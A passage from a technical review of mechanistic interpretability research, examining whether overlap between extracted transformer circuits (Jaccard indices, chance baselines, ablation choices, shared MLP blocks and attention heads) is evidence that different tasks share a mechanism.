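To check whether the transfer test would miss a real difference in mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers in which a single cue word determined which of two rules applied, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. In six of these networks, ablating attention heads damaged copying and spared the memorised answers, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. Edge overlap in these six was 0.79 within a rule and 0.21 between the rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore detect separate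 mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct. It could still miss advantages smaller than one or two percentage points, and it cannot detect differences inside a component.

One result fits Bayat Makou and colleagues' interpretation less well. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits for the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words. They attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words had more edges. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, where rare words did not consistently produce larger circuits, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, and band-specific edges again carried over almost completely.

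Variation within a task isn't always noise, however. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 kinds of problem by the number of digits in each operand and scored the importance of every edge in Gemma 2 2B for each kind. The score patterns fell into about five groups, including one for problems with a longer first number and another for problems with a longer second number. Accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20% between problems that differed only in operand order. Sun concludes that the model does not treat addition as commutative. Random noise would be unlikely to produce groups that follow the number of digits, and here, unlike in the copying task, performance varied along with the circuits. But Sun had only one circuit for each kind of problem, so we don't know how closely two extractions for the same kind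 would agree. Sun also didn't test whether a circuit for one kind works on another.

### More than one correct answer

Repeated extractions could disagree because the method is imprecise, which a better method would fix, or because there is no single right circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. On average, they found 536 consistent ways to read the neurons of each of these circuits as logic gates.

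Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". They tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, and both passed perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether. This also weakens the definition of a shared algorithm in terms of causal abstraction. If two algorithms can fit a network perfectly on one task, finding an algorithm that fits it on two tasks does not prove that the network runs that algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

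As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number of readings, up to about four gates, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than the toy networks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

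Several circuits can be correct for the same task if some heads are redundant. Suppose a task needs five indispensable heads and five further steps, each of which either of two heads can carry out. A method that deletes heads one by one can remove the first head of a pair without harming performance, but then has to keep the second. Every extraction therefore contains ten heads and performs the task perfectly. If the surviving member of each pair is random, two extractions share the five indispensable heads and on average 2.5 of the others, which gives a Jaccard index of about 7.5/12.5, or 0.6. By contrast, patching each head separately in the intact network misses both members of every pair, because when one is patched the other can still carry out the step.

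Bayat Makou and colleagues explain their results in much the same way. But deleting any one of their 75 alternative circuits from the full model reduced accuracy to less than half a percent, so the remaining edges did not contain a complete backup that could do the task. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

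### Thresholds and ablation choices

Researchers normally judge a circuit by its faithfulness, but this score depends on how they choose to measure it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the score was highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. They argue that the ablation partly determines what the circuit must do. In the agreement task, for example, the circuit has to supply only whether the verb is singular or plural when the activations outside it come from the corrupted prompt, but it has to supply everything needed to predict the verb when those activations are set to zero.

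The 2026 copying study measured this sensitivity. In the largest model, adding band-specific edges to the common core raised accuracy by 0.76 when the excluded edges carried activity from a corrupted prompt, by 0.14 when they carried average activity, and by less than 0.01 when they were set to zero. The results also depended on which edges counted as part of the circuit. Many researchers leave all of a selected component's outgoing edges intact, including those the method did not select. In the largest model, this raised the common core's measured accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

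Overlap depends on the threshold used to extract the circuits. Moving the ACDC threshold one step up or down changed a circuit's size by a factor of about two or three. This limits the Jaccard index between the smaller and larger circuits to 0.33 to 0.5, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. But the transfer results changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. Overlap also depends on the extraction method. For the same model and prompts, circuits from ACDC and equally large circuits from EAP-IG had an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60.

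### Reading overlap against a ceiling

If repeated extractions for one task agree only to a degree r, two tasks with exactly the same mechanism should overlap by about r, not by 1. In the example with redundant pairs, they would have an index of about 0.6, and a researcher who expected 1 would wrongly conclude that they share only part of their mechanism. A simple correction expresses the overlap J as a fraction of the distance between chance and the ceiling:

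rescaled overlap = (J − c) / (r − c)

where c is the overlap expected by chance between circuits of the same size. Two cases from Bayat Makou and colleagues show the difference this makes. For Pythia 1.4B, c follows from the fact that the circuits contain about 2.8% of all edges.

| | J | r | c | Rescaled overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rare and common words, Pythia 1.4B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
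| Copying and recalling a memorised answer, small transformers | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

An index of 0.37 is close to the maximum possible in Pythia 1.4B, but in the small transformers the same index would give a rescaled overlap of only 0.35.

The correction is approximate, because noise does not shrink the Jaccard index in strict proportion. Measured overlap can also exceed the ceiling. In the agreement study, circuits from different bands in Pythia 410M overlapped slightly more (0.69) than circuits from the same band (0.63). When two tasks have very different ceilings, as Inside and Number did, no single value of r is right, and it is safer to report both ceilings.

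The value of r also depends on what researchers vary between repeats. Rerunning a deterministic method on identical prompts gives an r of 1 but does not test reliability. Circuits for two tasks come from different prompts, so the repeats need fresh prompts too, and if each task has its own retrained network, they also need fresh training seeds. A low r shows that a single extraction cannot be trusted to list the parts the task uses, but a high r does not establish the first premise, because the method may miss the same component every time.

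### Different parts, same performance

Defenders of circuit extraction can reply that structural disagreement doesn't matter if the circuits work equally well, and the copying study gives them good evidence. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions for a band, yet a circuit from one sample of prompts did just as well on another sample. On this view, an extraction finds one set of parts that is enough for the task, rather than the set the task uses. Méloux and colleagues allow that this may be all a researcher needs to predict or control what the network does.

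The reply supports the circuits but weakens the case for the overlap measure. If many different circuits perform equally well, the Jaccard index partly reflects which of them the method happened to pick. Low overlap is then weak evidence that two tasks have different mechanisms, unless r is high. High overlap is less likely to arise by chance, so it still suggests that the tasks depend on the same parts, although noise makes it rarer even when the tasks share a mechanism.

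Researchers can reduce the noise by extracting several circuits per task and keeping only the edges that most of them contain. In the copying study, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Researchers can also measure cross-task faithfulness, which tests directly whether one task's circuit works on the other, but the result still depends on the ablation method. In Pythia 1.4B, the share of the benefit that carried over to other bands was 97% when ablation substituted activity from corrupted prompts and 66% when it substituted average activity, although with average activity the difference between a circuit's own band and the others was not statistically significant.

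## How much overlap unrelated tasks have

Even if an extraction method finds exactly the parts that each task uses, two tasks may share many parts only because every task needs them, or because the circuits take up so much of the network that they must overlap. The second premise therefore requires two baselines: the overlap between randomly chosen parts and the overlap between circuits for tasks that have little in common.

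### Overlap by chance

Suppose a network has N parts, and two circuits each contain k of them, chosen at random. Each part of the first circuit has a probability of k/N of also being in the second, so on average the circuits share

k × k/N = k²/N

parts. Dividing by the number of parts in either circuit gives the Jaccard index to expect by chance:

J ≈ (k²/N) / (2k − k²/N) = k / (2N − k)

For circuits of unequal sizes a and b, the expected number of shared parts is ab/N.

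The 234 components of Gemma 2 2B are 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, one block per layer. Two circuits that each contain 23 randomly chosen components, about a tenth of the total, share 23²/234 ≈ 2.3 components on average, which gives an index of about 0.05. Compared with that baseline, an index of 0.77 would look like very strong evidence that two tasks are connected.

But suppose both circuits consist entirely of MLP blocks. Their sizes add up to 46 blocks and the model has only 26, so at least 20 blocks must be in both. The index is then at least 20/26, or 0.77, whatever the tasks are.

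This is an idealisation, but real circuits can come close to it. When Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to extract circuits of about this size from Gemma 2 2B, 93.5% of the components were MLP blocks. A fairer baseline uses random circuits with the same numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks as the real ones. The table shows this baseline for Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Its indices are approximate because they are based on rounded averages of the circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report.

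| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Components in the model | 234 | 700 |
| MLP blocks among them | 26 | 28 |
| Typical circuit | 22 blocks, 1 head | 20 blocks, 38 heads |
| Index for random components | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Index for random components of the same types | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Index for the real circuits of two tasks | 0.77 | 0.35 |

In Gemma 2 2B, most of the overlap occurs because the circuits are made of MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, random circuits also overlap much more when they are matched to the real ones by component type, but the real circuits still overlap about twice as much as the matched random ones.

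A significance test does not solve the problem, because it has to assume one of these baselines. Hanna and colleagues calculate the probability that two random circuits of size k share exactly s parts as

C(k, s) × C(N − k, k − s) / C(N, k)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. For circuits of 23 components drawn from all 234, the probability of sharing 20 or more is less than one in a billion billion. For circuits of 23 MLP blocks drawn from 26, it is 1. In a later study of ten tasks in five models, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found that nearly all overlaps between circuits were significantly above chance if random circuits draw uniformly from all edges. They point out that the verdict depends on how one models a random circuit.

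When a model has very many parts, even a tiny overlap can be many times larger than chance. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) extracted circuits for one name-completion task, IOI, from GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of reasonable settings. The average index between two of these circuits was 0.14, about 45 times the 0.003 that chance would give for circuits of 200 edges out of 32,491. Yet the median pair had only 4% of its edges in common. In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024), circuits from different datasets each contained 5% of a model's weights and shared 13% to 18% of those weights, where chance would give 5%. Although this overlap was clearly above chance, more than four-fifths of each circuit lay outside the other.

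The baseline must also use the same kind of part as the measurement. Mahale found that random circuits of more than 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small touched all 156 heads and MLP blocks. Two such circuits share few edges but every component, so the index is 1 when calculated over components.

### Six tasks in five models

Random circuits don't have to perform any task, so researchers can't use them to find out what every task needs. They have to compare circuits for tasks with little in common. Li and Subramani did this with six tasks in five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3 4B.

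| Task | What the model has to do | How the corrupted prompt differs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | It contains a different sum |
| Boolean Logic | Evaluate an expression such as "true and (false or true)" | One change reverses the answer |
| IOI | Name the person who receives an object | The two names trade places |
| CopyColors | Read about coloured objects and pick the letter of the right colour | The answer options are in a different order |
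| ARC Easy | Pick the letter of the right answer to a science question | The answer options are in a different order |
| ARC Challenge | The same, with harder questions | The answer options are in a different order |

Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and a second method, relevance patching (RelP), to components and to single neurons. Like EAP-IG, RelP multiplies the change in a part's activity by a slope, but it calculates the slope with modified rules that keep the total importance constant from one layer to the next.

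With EAP-IG, component circuits for different tasks had an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.56. In the two Gemma models, every pair of tasks had an index of at least 0.62, and the circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI were identical. If an index above 0.6 counted as heavy overlap, every pair in these models would qualify, so by Bayes' rule, observing heavy overlap would not change the probability that two tasks share a mechanism.

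The two methods also selected different components. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task in the same model had an average index of only 0.23, so changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. The methods' importance scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, partly because EAP-IG selects more MLP blocks and relies more on early layers. Researchers who compared an EAP-IG circuit for one task with a published RelP circuit for another could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between mechanisms.

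Li and Subramani then tested whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for others. They set all its parts to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. For a task A, they define the specificity gap as

gap = loss on A from ablating A's circuit − average loss on A from ablating the other five circuits

They also compared each ablation with the removal of a random set of the same size and type from the rest of the model. They define the circuit's necessity as the difference in accuracy between the two, divided by the model's normal accuracy.

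| Circuits | Average overlap between tasks | Specificity gap (points) | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Components, RelP | about 0.38 | 5.4 | 0.11 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | at most 0.12 | 29.4 | 0.49 |
| Neurons, RelP | at most 0.12 | 26.8 | 0.50 |

Removing a task's EAP-IG component circuit badly hurt performance on that task, but removing another task's component circuit hurt it almost as much. The neuron circuits were far more specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani repeated the tests with average activity in place of zeros, in case the zeros had disrupted the models for unrelated reasons. The contrast remained. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit did 1.6 points more damage than removing another task's for component circuits, and 36.1 points more for neuron circuits.

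The gap of 0.7 points is not fully independent evidence, however. If two circuits share most of their parts, ablating either removes nearly the same things. Once an ablation has reduced the model to guessing, no other ablation can lower its performance much further, so differences between circuits may disappear. The random control is also limited in Gemma 2 2B, because a circuit with 22 of the 26 MLP blocks leaves only four outside it, too few for a random set of the same make-up.

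RelP circuits overlapped less, but this doesn't make RelP the better method, because removing its component circuits did little more damage than removing random sets (necessity 0.11). RelP's positive specificity gap also came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points, and was close to zero in the other three models.

Relatedness did have some effect. The two ARC tasks, which come from the same benchmark, had component circuits with an index of 0.76 to 0.96, among the highest in every model. Li and Subramani's results therefore leave open that the second premise holds for some pairs, but they show that even a high index needs to be compared with those of other pairs in the same model.

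### Ablating shared and exclusive parts

The component circuits overlapped heavily, but each also contained components that another task's circuit lacked, and a task-specific mechanism might lie in those. To check, Li and Subramani used stricter circuits, keeping only components that were in the top 10% for all 1,000 examples of a task. For every pair of tasks, they separately ablated the shared components and the components exclusive to each circuit.

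Ablating the shared components caused the largest loss of accuracy on every task except Addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task generally reduced accuracy on the other tasks at least as much as on that task. For Boolean Logic, IOI and CopyColors, ablating the exclusive components was not much worse than ablating a random set.

Li and Subramani suggest that these exclusive components may contribute to the task without being enough to support it, or that they may be noise from the extraction method. Most of the band-specific edges in the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues were noise of this kind. The strict selection rule could easily produce such noise. A component in the top 10% for all 1,000 examples of one task and 999 examples of another would count as exclusive to the first, though it matters almost equally for both.

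For Addition, however, ablating the components exclusive to its circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on that task and an average of 25% on the other tasks. So at least some task-specific machinery can be visible at the level of heads and MLP blocks. A Jaccard index can mislead even when it is correct, because it counts every component equally, and here the few components exclusive to Addition mattered most for it.

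### Neurons and sparse features

The neuron circuits hardly overlapped. The index was at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks in every model, except the two ARC tasks, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports a similar pattern for six instruction-following tasks. In that study, restoring 2,000 neurons found for one task usually recovered the most performance on that task, but it also recovered some on the others.

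Low overlap between neuron circuits can still be above chance. In Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report imply that two tasks' circuits share about 90 neurons, while random circuits of the same sizes would share about 15. Many of these pairs would therefore show significant overlap when tested against random neurons, even though the index is only about 0.02.

The neuron circuits were more specific but less complete. With EAP-IG, the component circuit for a whole task typically covered 88.6% of the components that mattered for a single example, while the neuron circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered. Different addition problems, for example, depended largely on different neurons, so a circuit built from neurons that recur across examples leaves out most of those the model uses on any one example.

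Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy unchanged, even though its neurons had recurred in at least half of the examples. Li and Subramani then examined finer parts with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Of the 425,984 features in the dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, 256 were common to most IOI examples. Ablating those did no harm either, but ablating each example's own most important features sharply reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, and that the features that select the name vary between examples.

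Otherwise, the feature circuits were much like neuron circuits. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. The feature circuits were about a tenth as large, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. They covered 17.3% of the features that mattered for a single example, compared with 9.4% for neurons in this model, but most of the improvement came from Addition. A larger dictionary didn't help on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried it.

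The autoencoders missed some of each layer's activity, from 6% in the first layer to 53% in a later one, and the ablations left that activity in place. The feature results also come from only one model. They suggest that using finer parts reduces the overlap between unrelated tasks, but not that any available choice of parts yields circuits that are both specific to a task and stable across its examples.

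### Why nearly every task needs the same components

Li and Subramani found 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama 3.2 3B. Fourteen were MLP blocks, although MLP blocks make up only 4% of the model's components. The smallest of the six circuits contained 16 MLP blocks, so the tasks could have shared at most 16. Six random circuits with the same numbers of MLP blocks and attention heads would share about three MLP blocks on average and almost no heads.

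Hanna and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in their 2025 study. In all five models, every circuit for their ten tasks contained every MLP block. Almost all the edges shared by every circuit ran from one MLP block to another. The researchers call this common network an "MLP backbone". It covered the whole depth of the model, so it is not just an early stage that turns fragments of text into words.

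The architecture partly explains the backbone, because each layer has many attention heads but only one MLP block, which processes every token. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks store knowledge, turn tokens into a form later layers can use, and adjust information about position. Any task may need these operations.

Patching can find general-purpose components even though it leaves out those whose activity is the same on the two prompts being compared, because a general-purpose component can still respond to the difference between the prompts. For example, a block that converts every word into a more useful form will produce different outputs for "key" and "keys", and for 47 and 63. Patching will find it in both tasks because the information that determines the answer passes through it.

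Unrelated tasks can also overlap because an MLP block is a very large unit. Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons in each block. If a task depended on 2,242 neurons spread evenly over the model, each of the 26 blocks would contain about 86 of them. A second task could use 2,242 entirely different neurons, and both tasks would still depend on every block. Block scores make this overlap more likely to appear, because a block's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activity and its score adds up their contributions. Tasks can even share a single neuron while using different features, because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons.

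The three shared heads in Llama 3.2 3B illustrate what general-purpose parts may do. Li and Subramani recorded where each head attended just before the model answered, on 16 prompts per task. One head sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text and only 10% to the body of the prompt. Researchers call such a head an attention sink because most of its attention goes to a token that carries little information. Another head sent 74% to the body of the prompt, much of it to what mattered for the task: the digits in Addition, the truth values in Boolean Logic and the names in IOI. The third split its attention between the initial marker and the prompt, and favoured the answer letters in the multiple-choice tasks.

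The head that attends to digits, truth values and names may well perform the same operation in all six tasks, such as collecting the relevant items from the prompt. Attention patterns alone can't establish this, because they show where a head gets its information but not how later parts of the model use it. But if the head does perform the same operation, the tasks share a step.

This would fit Li and Subramani's suggestion that training favours reusable routines. They acknowledge that their tests treat a lack of specificity as a flaw in the circuits, which assumes that different tasks should have separate circuits. If the reuse is real, the shared core is worth studying in its own right. They give the example of in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, probably by applying the same retrieval operations to new material.

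*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) provides some evidence that overlap can reflect a shared mechanism. The paper studies contextual entrainment, the tendency of language models to reuse material from their prompts. Searches for attention heads specific to one kind of relation returned different sets, but the sets repeatedly shared heads that also worked for other families of relations. The paper concludes that the apparent specificity partly reflects different uses of one general mechanism for following the context. This is better evidence of reuse than an overlap count, because intervening on the shared heads had an effect.

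Even when tasks really do reuse components, overlap between two of them doesn't show that the pair shares a mechanism, since a head that Addition and IOI share may serve the other four tasks as well. Li and Subramani make this objection to earlier work, including *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which found that two tasks had 78% of their attention heads in common. Without a comparison with unrelated tasks, readers can't tell how much of such an overlap is particular to the pair.

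### What an overlap claim needs to rule out

The most direct control is to extract circuits for several unrelated tasks from the same model, with the same method and settings, and report every pairwise index. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) compares circuits for operations on strings of symbols and reports an index of 0.36 to 0.42 among the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting. Most other pairs had an index of 0.20 to 0.30, so only the remaining 0.06 to 0.22 could be particular to these three operations. Hanna and colleagues found a clearer case in 2025, when the circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming a capital's country had an edge index of 0.43, compared with a median of 0.11 for all pairs.

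Some researchers instead remove the components common to all tasks before they compare circuits. This also requires a varied set of tasks. If every task in the set is a multiple-choice quiz, a component used only for multiple-choice questions can look common to all tasks.

Random baselines still help estimate how much overlap the circuits' size and make-up would produce. Researchers can count each circuit's heads and MLP blocks in each part of the model, draw many random circuits with the same counts, and compare their overlap with that of the real circuits. Each random circuit has to match the size of its real counterpart. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, conclusions drawn from real circuits appeared less stable than those drawn from random ones, but at a fixed size they were more stable.

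Layers matter because circuits are rarely spread evenly through a model. Two random circuits of 58 components in Llama 3.2 3B have an expected index of 0.04. If both circuits come entirely from the second half of the model, the expected index doubles to 0.09. But MLP blocks can't be randomized while matching both type and layer exactly, because each layer has only one, so the random circuit would contain the same blocks as the real one. Researchers can match blocks within broader groups of layers, or leave them out and test only the attention heads.

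Counting only heads, tasks in Llama 3.2 3B overlap more than chance predicts. Two tasks share about 30 components on average. Given the number of blocks in each circuit, at most 17 or 18 of these can be blocks, so at least 12 must be heads, whereas randomly chosen heads would give an overlap of about two. This excess is an average over mostly unrelated tasks, so even if a particular pair of tasks overlaps more than a well-matched random baseline, that does not show that the two have anything special in common.

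The way software breaks ties between heads' scores can also create overlap. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from differently trained versions of a model that predicts steps in mathematical proofs. The sets of the ten highest-scoring heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule broke ties, but much less when ties were broken at random. If the same 50 heads tie for the top score in two models and the software always takes the first ten on its list, the two circuits will share all ten, even though those heads scored no higher than the other 40.

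Comparisons also need to control for prompt format and answer tokens. Under RelP, the CopyColors circuit had an index of 0.46 to 0.86 with the ARC circuits, although CopyColors involves finding a colour in a passage and the ARC tasks require knowledge of science. All three tasks require the letter of an answer, and their corrupted prompts differ from the clean ones only in the order of the options. When a science question comes before the options, the model's activity during the question is the same in both runs, so patching can't detect a component that retrieves the relevant fact at that stage. Patching is much more likely to find the components that connect an answer to its letter, which all three tasks need.

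A researcher who wants to claim that a model adds and subtracts with the same mechanism could therefore also test copying the first of two numbers and copying the second. The prompts for all four tasks would have the same layout and range of answers, and each corrupted prompt would change the same number. If the overlap index were 0.70 for addition and subtraction and 0.68 for addition and copying, reading numbers and producing a number would explain almost all of the overlap.

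## Whether shared parts play the same role in both tasks

Two tasks can share far more parts than unrelated tasks do, even if those parts play different roles in each task. To test the third premise, researchers have to find out what information each shared part responds to in each task and what later parts do with its output. They have done this for only a few pairs of tasks, mostly in small models.

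### Names and colours

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied two tasks that look quite different. In IOI, the model has to work out that John gave the drink to Mary. The Colored Objects prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the pencil's colour. It starts with a solved example, which is enough to make the model answer with a colour.

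The researchers used path patching on GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. As in activation patching, they replaced a head's output with its output on another prompt, but they let the change reach only one chosen destination and held the other heads at their original activity. They began with the heads that affect the final scores directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and continued backwards. This showed which heads mattered and which later heads each one affected.

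The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads found in either, so the 78% overlap in the paper is a Jaccard index. Random circuits of the same sizes would have an index of about 0.04.

| Heads | In IOI | In Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Detect that "John" occurs twice | Detect that "pencil" occurs twice |
| Inhibition heads | Turn the mover heads away from "John" | Active, but with no useful effect |
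| Content gatherer heads | Not in the circuit | Turn the mover heads towards the pencil's colour |
| Mover heads | Copy the name they attend to | Copy the colour they attend to |
| Negative mover head | Lowers the score of "John" | Mostly idle |

The two tasks share the heads that detect repetition and the mover heads, which copy the answer. Merullo and colleagues found that the more attention a mover head paid to a word, the more its output raised that word's score, both for names in IOI and for colours in Colored Objects. When they blocked the content gatherer heads' attention to the question, accuracy on Colored Objects fell from about 50% to 35%, close to random choice among three colours. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same layers had no effect.

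Li and Subramani object that a high overlap needs a comparison with unrelated tasks, and the appendix also partly provides one. One comparison task was to complete an event's end year so that it falls after the start year, and the other was to name a country's capital. Only 17% to 25% of the components in these circuits also appeared in the circuits for IOI or Colored Objects. However, more than half of the components in the capitals circuit and half of those in the year circuit were MLP blocks, which the main comparison left out. Counting only heads raises the figures to between 33% and 57%. For the main pair, the figure is 89%, since 25 of the 28 heads in the Colored Objects circuit are also in the IOI circuit. The main pair still overlaps more, but some of its shared heads also copy answers or match repeated patterns in other tasks.

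### Repairing a circuit

GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name in IOI but chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. When it was wrong, it always chose one of the other two colours in the question's list. The inhibition heads seemed to cause these errors, since they spread their attention over all three colours instead of concentrating on the two wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours.

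| Heads redirected | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The gain in accuracy alone is weak evidence about what role the heads play. The researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so any head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, as the negative mover head does, would raise accuracy.

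The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. After the intervention, their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour stayed high or increased, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. We would expect these changes from the IOI circuit, where the inhibition heads redirect the mover heads' attention. So the mover heads respond to the inhibition signal the same way whether the candidate answers are names or colours.

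The four redirected heads, however, belonged only to the IOI circuit. The experiment shows that they can play their IOI role in Colored Objects when their attention is corrected, but they don't do so in the unaltered model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that information about which object the question concerns may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use.

### Numerals, number words and months

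Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, chose tasks with a more obvious connection. GPT-2 small had to continue sequences of numerals, number words or months whose items were spread across short sentences, such as ones saying when people were born. The circuits for the three tasks shared four heads whose removal reduced the circuit's performance on each task by at least a quarter.

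| Head | What it attends to | Loss, numerals | Loss, number words | Loss, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Repeated tokens | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | Members of a sequence that are in order | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | The most recent members | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | The last member | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Head 0.1 probably responds to repetition in general, not to sequences in particular. Every prompt repeats a phrase such as "born in", and earlier work on IOI had found that this head detects repetition. Head 4.4 is more specialised. When Lan and colleagues gave the model months in order and numerals in random order, the head connected the months to each other but not the numerals.

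It can be hard to decide whether a shared part plays the same role in both tasks, as with head 9.1. Lan and colleagues passed single tokens through the head's output weights and looked at which tokens it promoted. For "78" these were 79, 80 and 81. The head promoted the next number for 87% of numerals up to 100 and 91% of number words, compared with about 3% for the average head. But for "August" it promoted "eighth" and "ninth", and when given a month, it never promoted a month in any case they tried.

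Head 9.1 writes the next member of the sequence for numerals and number words but not for months. It may still play the same role in all three tasks if that role is to indicate the next rank, with a later part turning "ninth" into "September". The MLP block in the same layer could do this, since the right answer usually becomes the model's top prediction only after that block, but Lan and colleagues did not test whether it does. The head also gave the next rank for only 31% of months, which weakens the evidence for the broader role.

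### One grammatical process in two languages

Evidence that related tasks share parts with the same roles would be more convincing if the model also used different parts where the tasks differ. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model handles a grammatical process the same way in English and Chinese, and whether it uses separate parts for a process that only English has.

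To study a process common to both languages, Zhang and colleagues translated IOI into Chinese and recorded how often each head of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, was active in each language. The correlation was 0.72 between English and Chinese IOI, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an English task about verb tense. Many of the heads active in both English tasks were also active in Chinese IOI, so they may be general-purpose heads. The researchers then tested the roles of the important heads one type at a time, and most had the same role in both languages.

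To study a process that differs between English and Chinese, Zhang and colleagues used sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which the model should continue with "walked". In Chinese, the verb stays the same. In Qwen2-0.5B, a group of copy heads promoted the right verb in both languages, and ablating them harmed both tasks. Changing the verb's form depended on other parts. When Zhang and colleagues ablated the last few MLP blocks, the share of English prompts where the right verb was the top prediction fell from 58% to 18%. In Chinese it fell from 25% to 24%, although it had less room to fall because it started lower.

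Two past-tense heads also mattered in English, where they suppressed the present-tense form. These heads still promoted past-tense words when the input was Chinese, but ablating them did not harm the Chinese task. The correct verb instead rose about five places in the ranking on average. A head's output is therefore not enough to establish its role, because the rest of the model may use that output in one task but not in another.

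### How one part can have several roles

Some parts belong to two circuits because they do a different job in each. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that promotes the next item in a sequence in some contexts and an acronym in others. After "the First Limited Corporation", for example, it could promote "Second" or "FLC". The same head also copies earlier words and promotes numbers larger than a number already in the text.

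*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar case in GPT-2 small. One head in layer 10 helps to copy digits and to predict the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. Ablating that head harmed both tasks more than ablating any other head in the layer. The ten most prominent features were all closely related in only 14 of the model's 144 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. That estimate depends on which features one considers related, and a single operation may be useful in contexts that look unrelated.

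Superposition is one reason why parts take on several jobs. In superposition, a network represents each feature as a direction, that is, a pattern of activity across several neurons. Two neurons can hold three features if the directions point as far apart as possible:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the activity of each neuron by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. When only f₂ is present, the neurons have the values −0.5 and 0.87. The reading for f₂ is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the totals for f₁ and f₃ are both −0.5, which become 0, so the network recovers the right feature. When f₂ and f₃ are both present, the neurons have the values −1 and 0, and each of the two features has a reading of only 0.5. The scheme therefore works best for features that rarely occur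 together.

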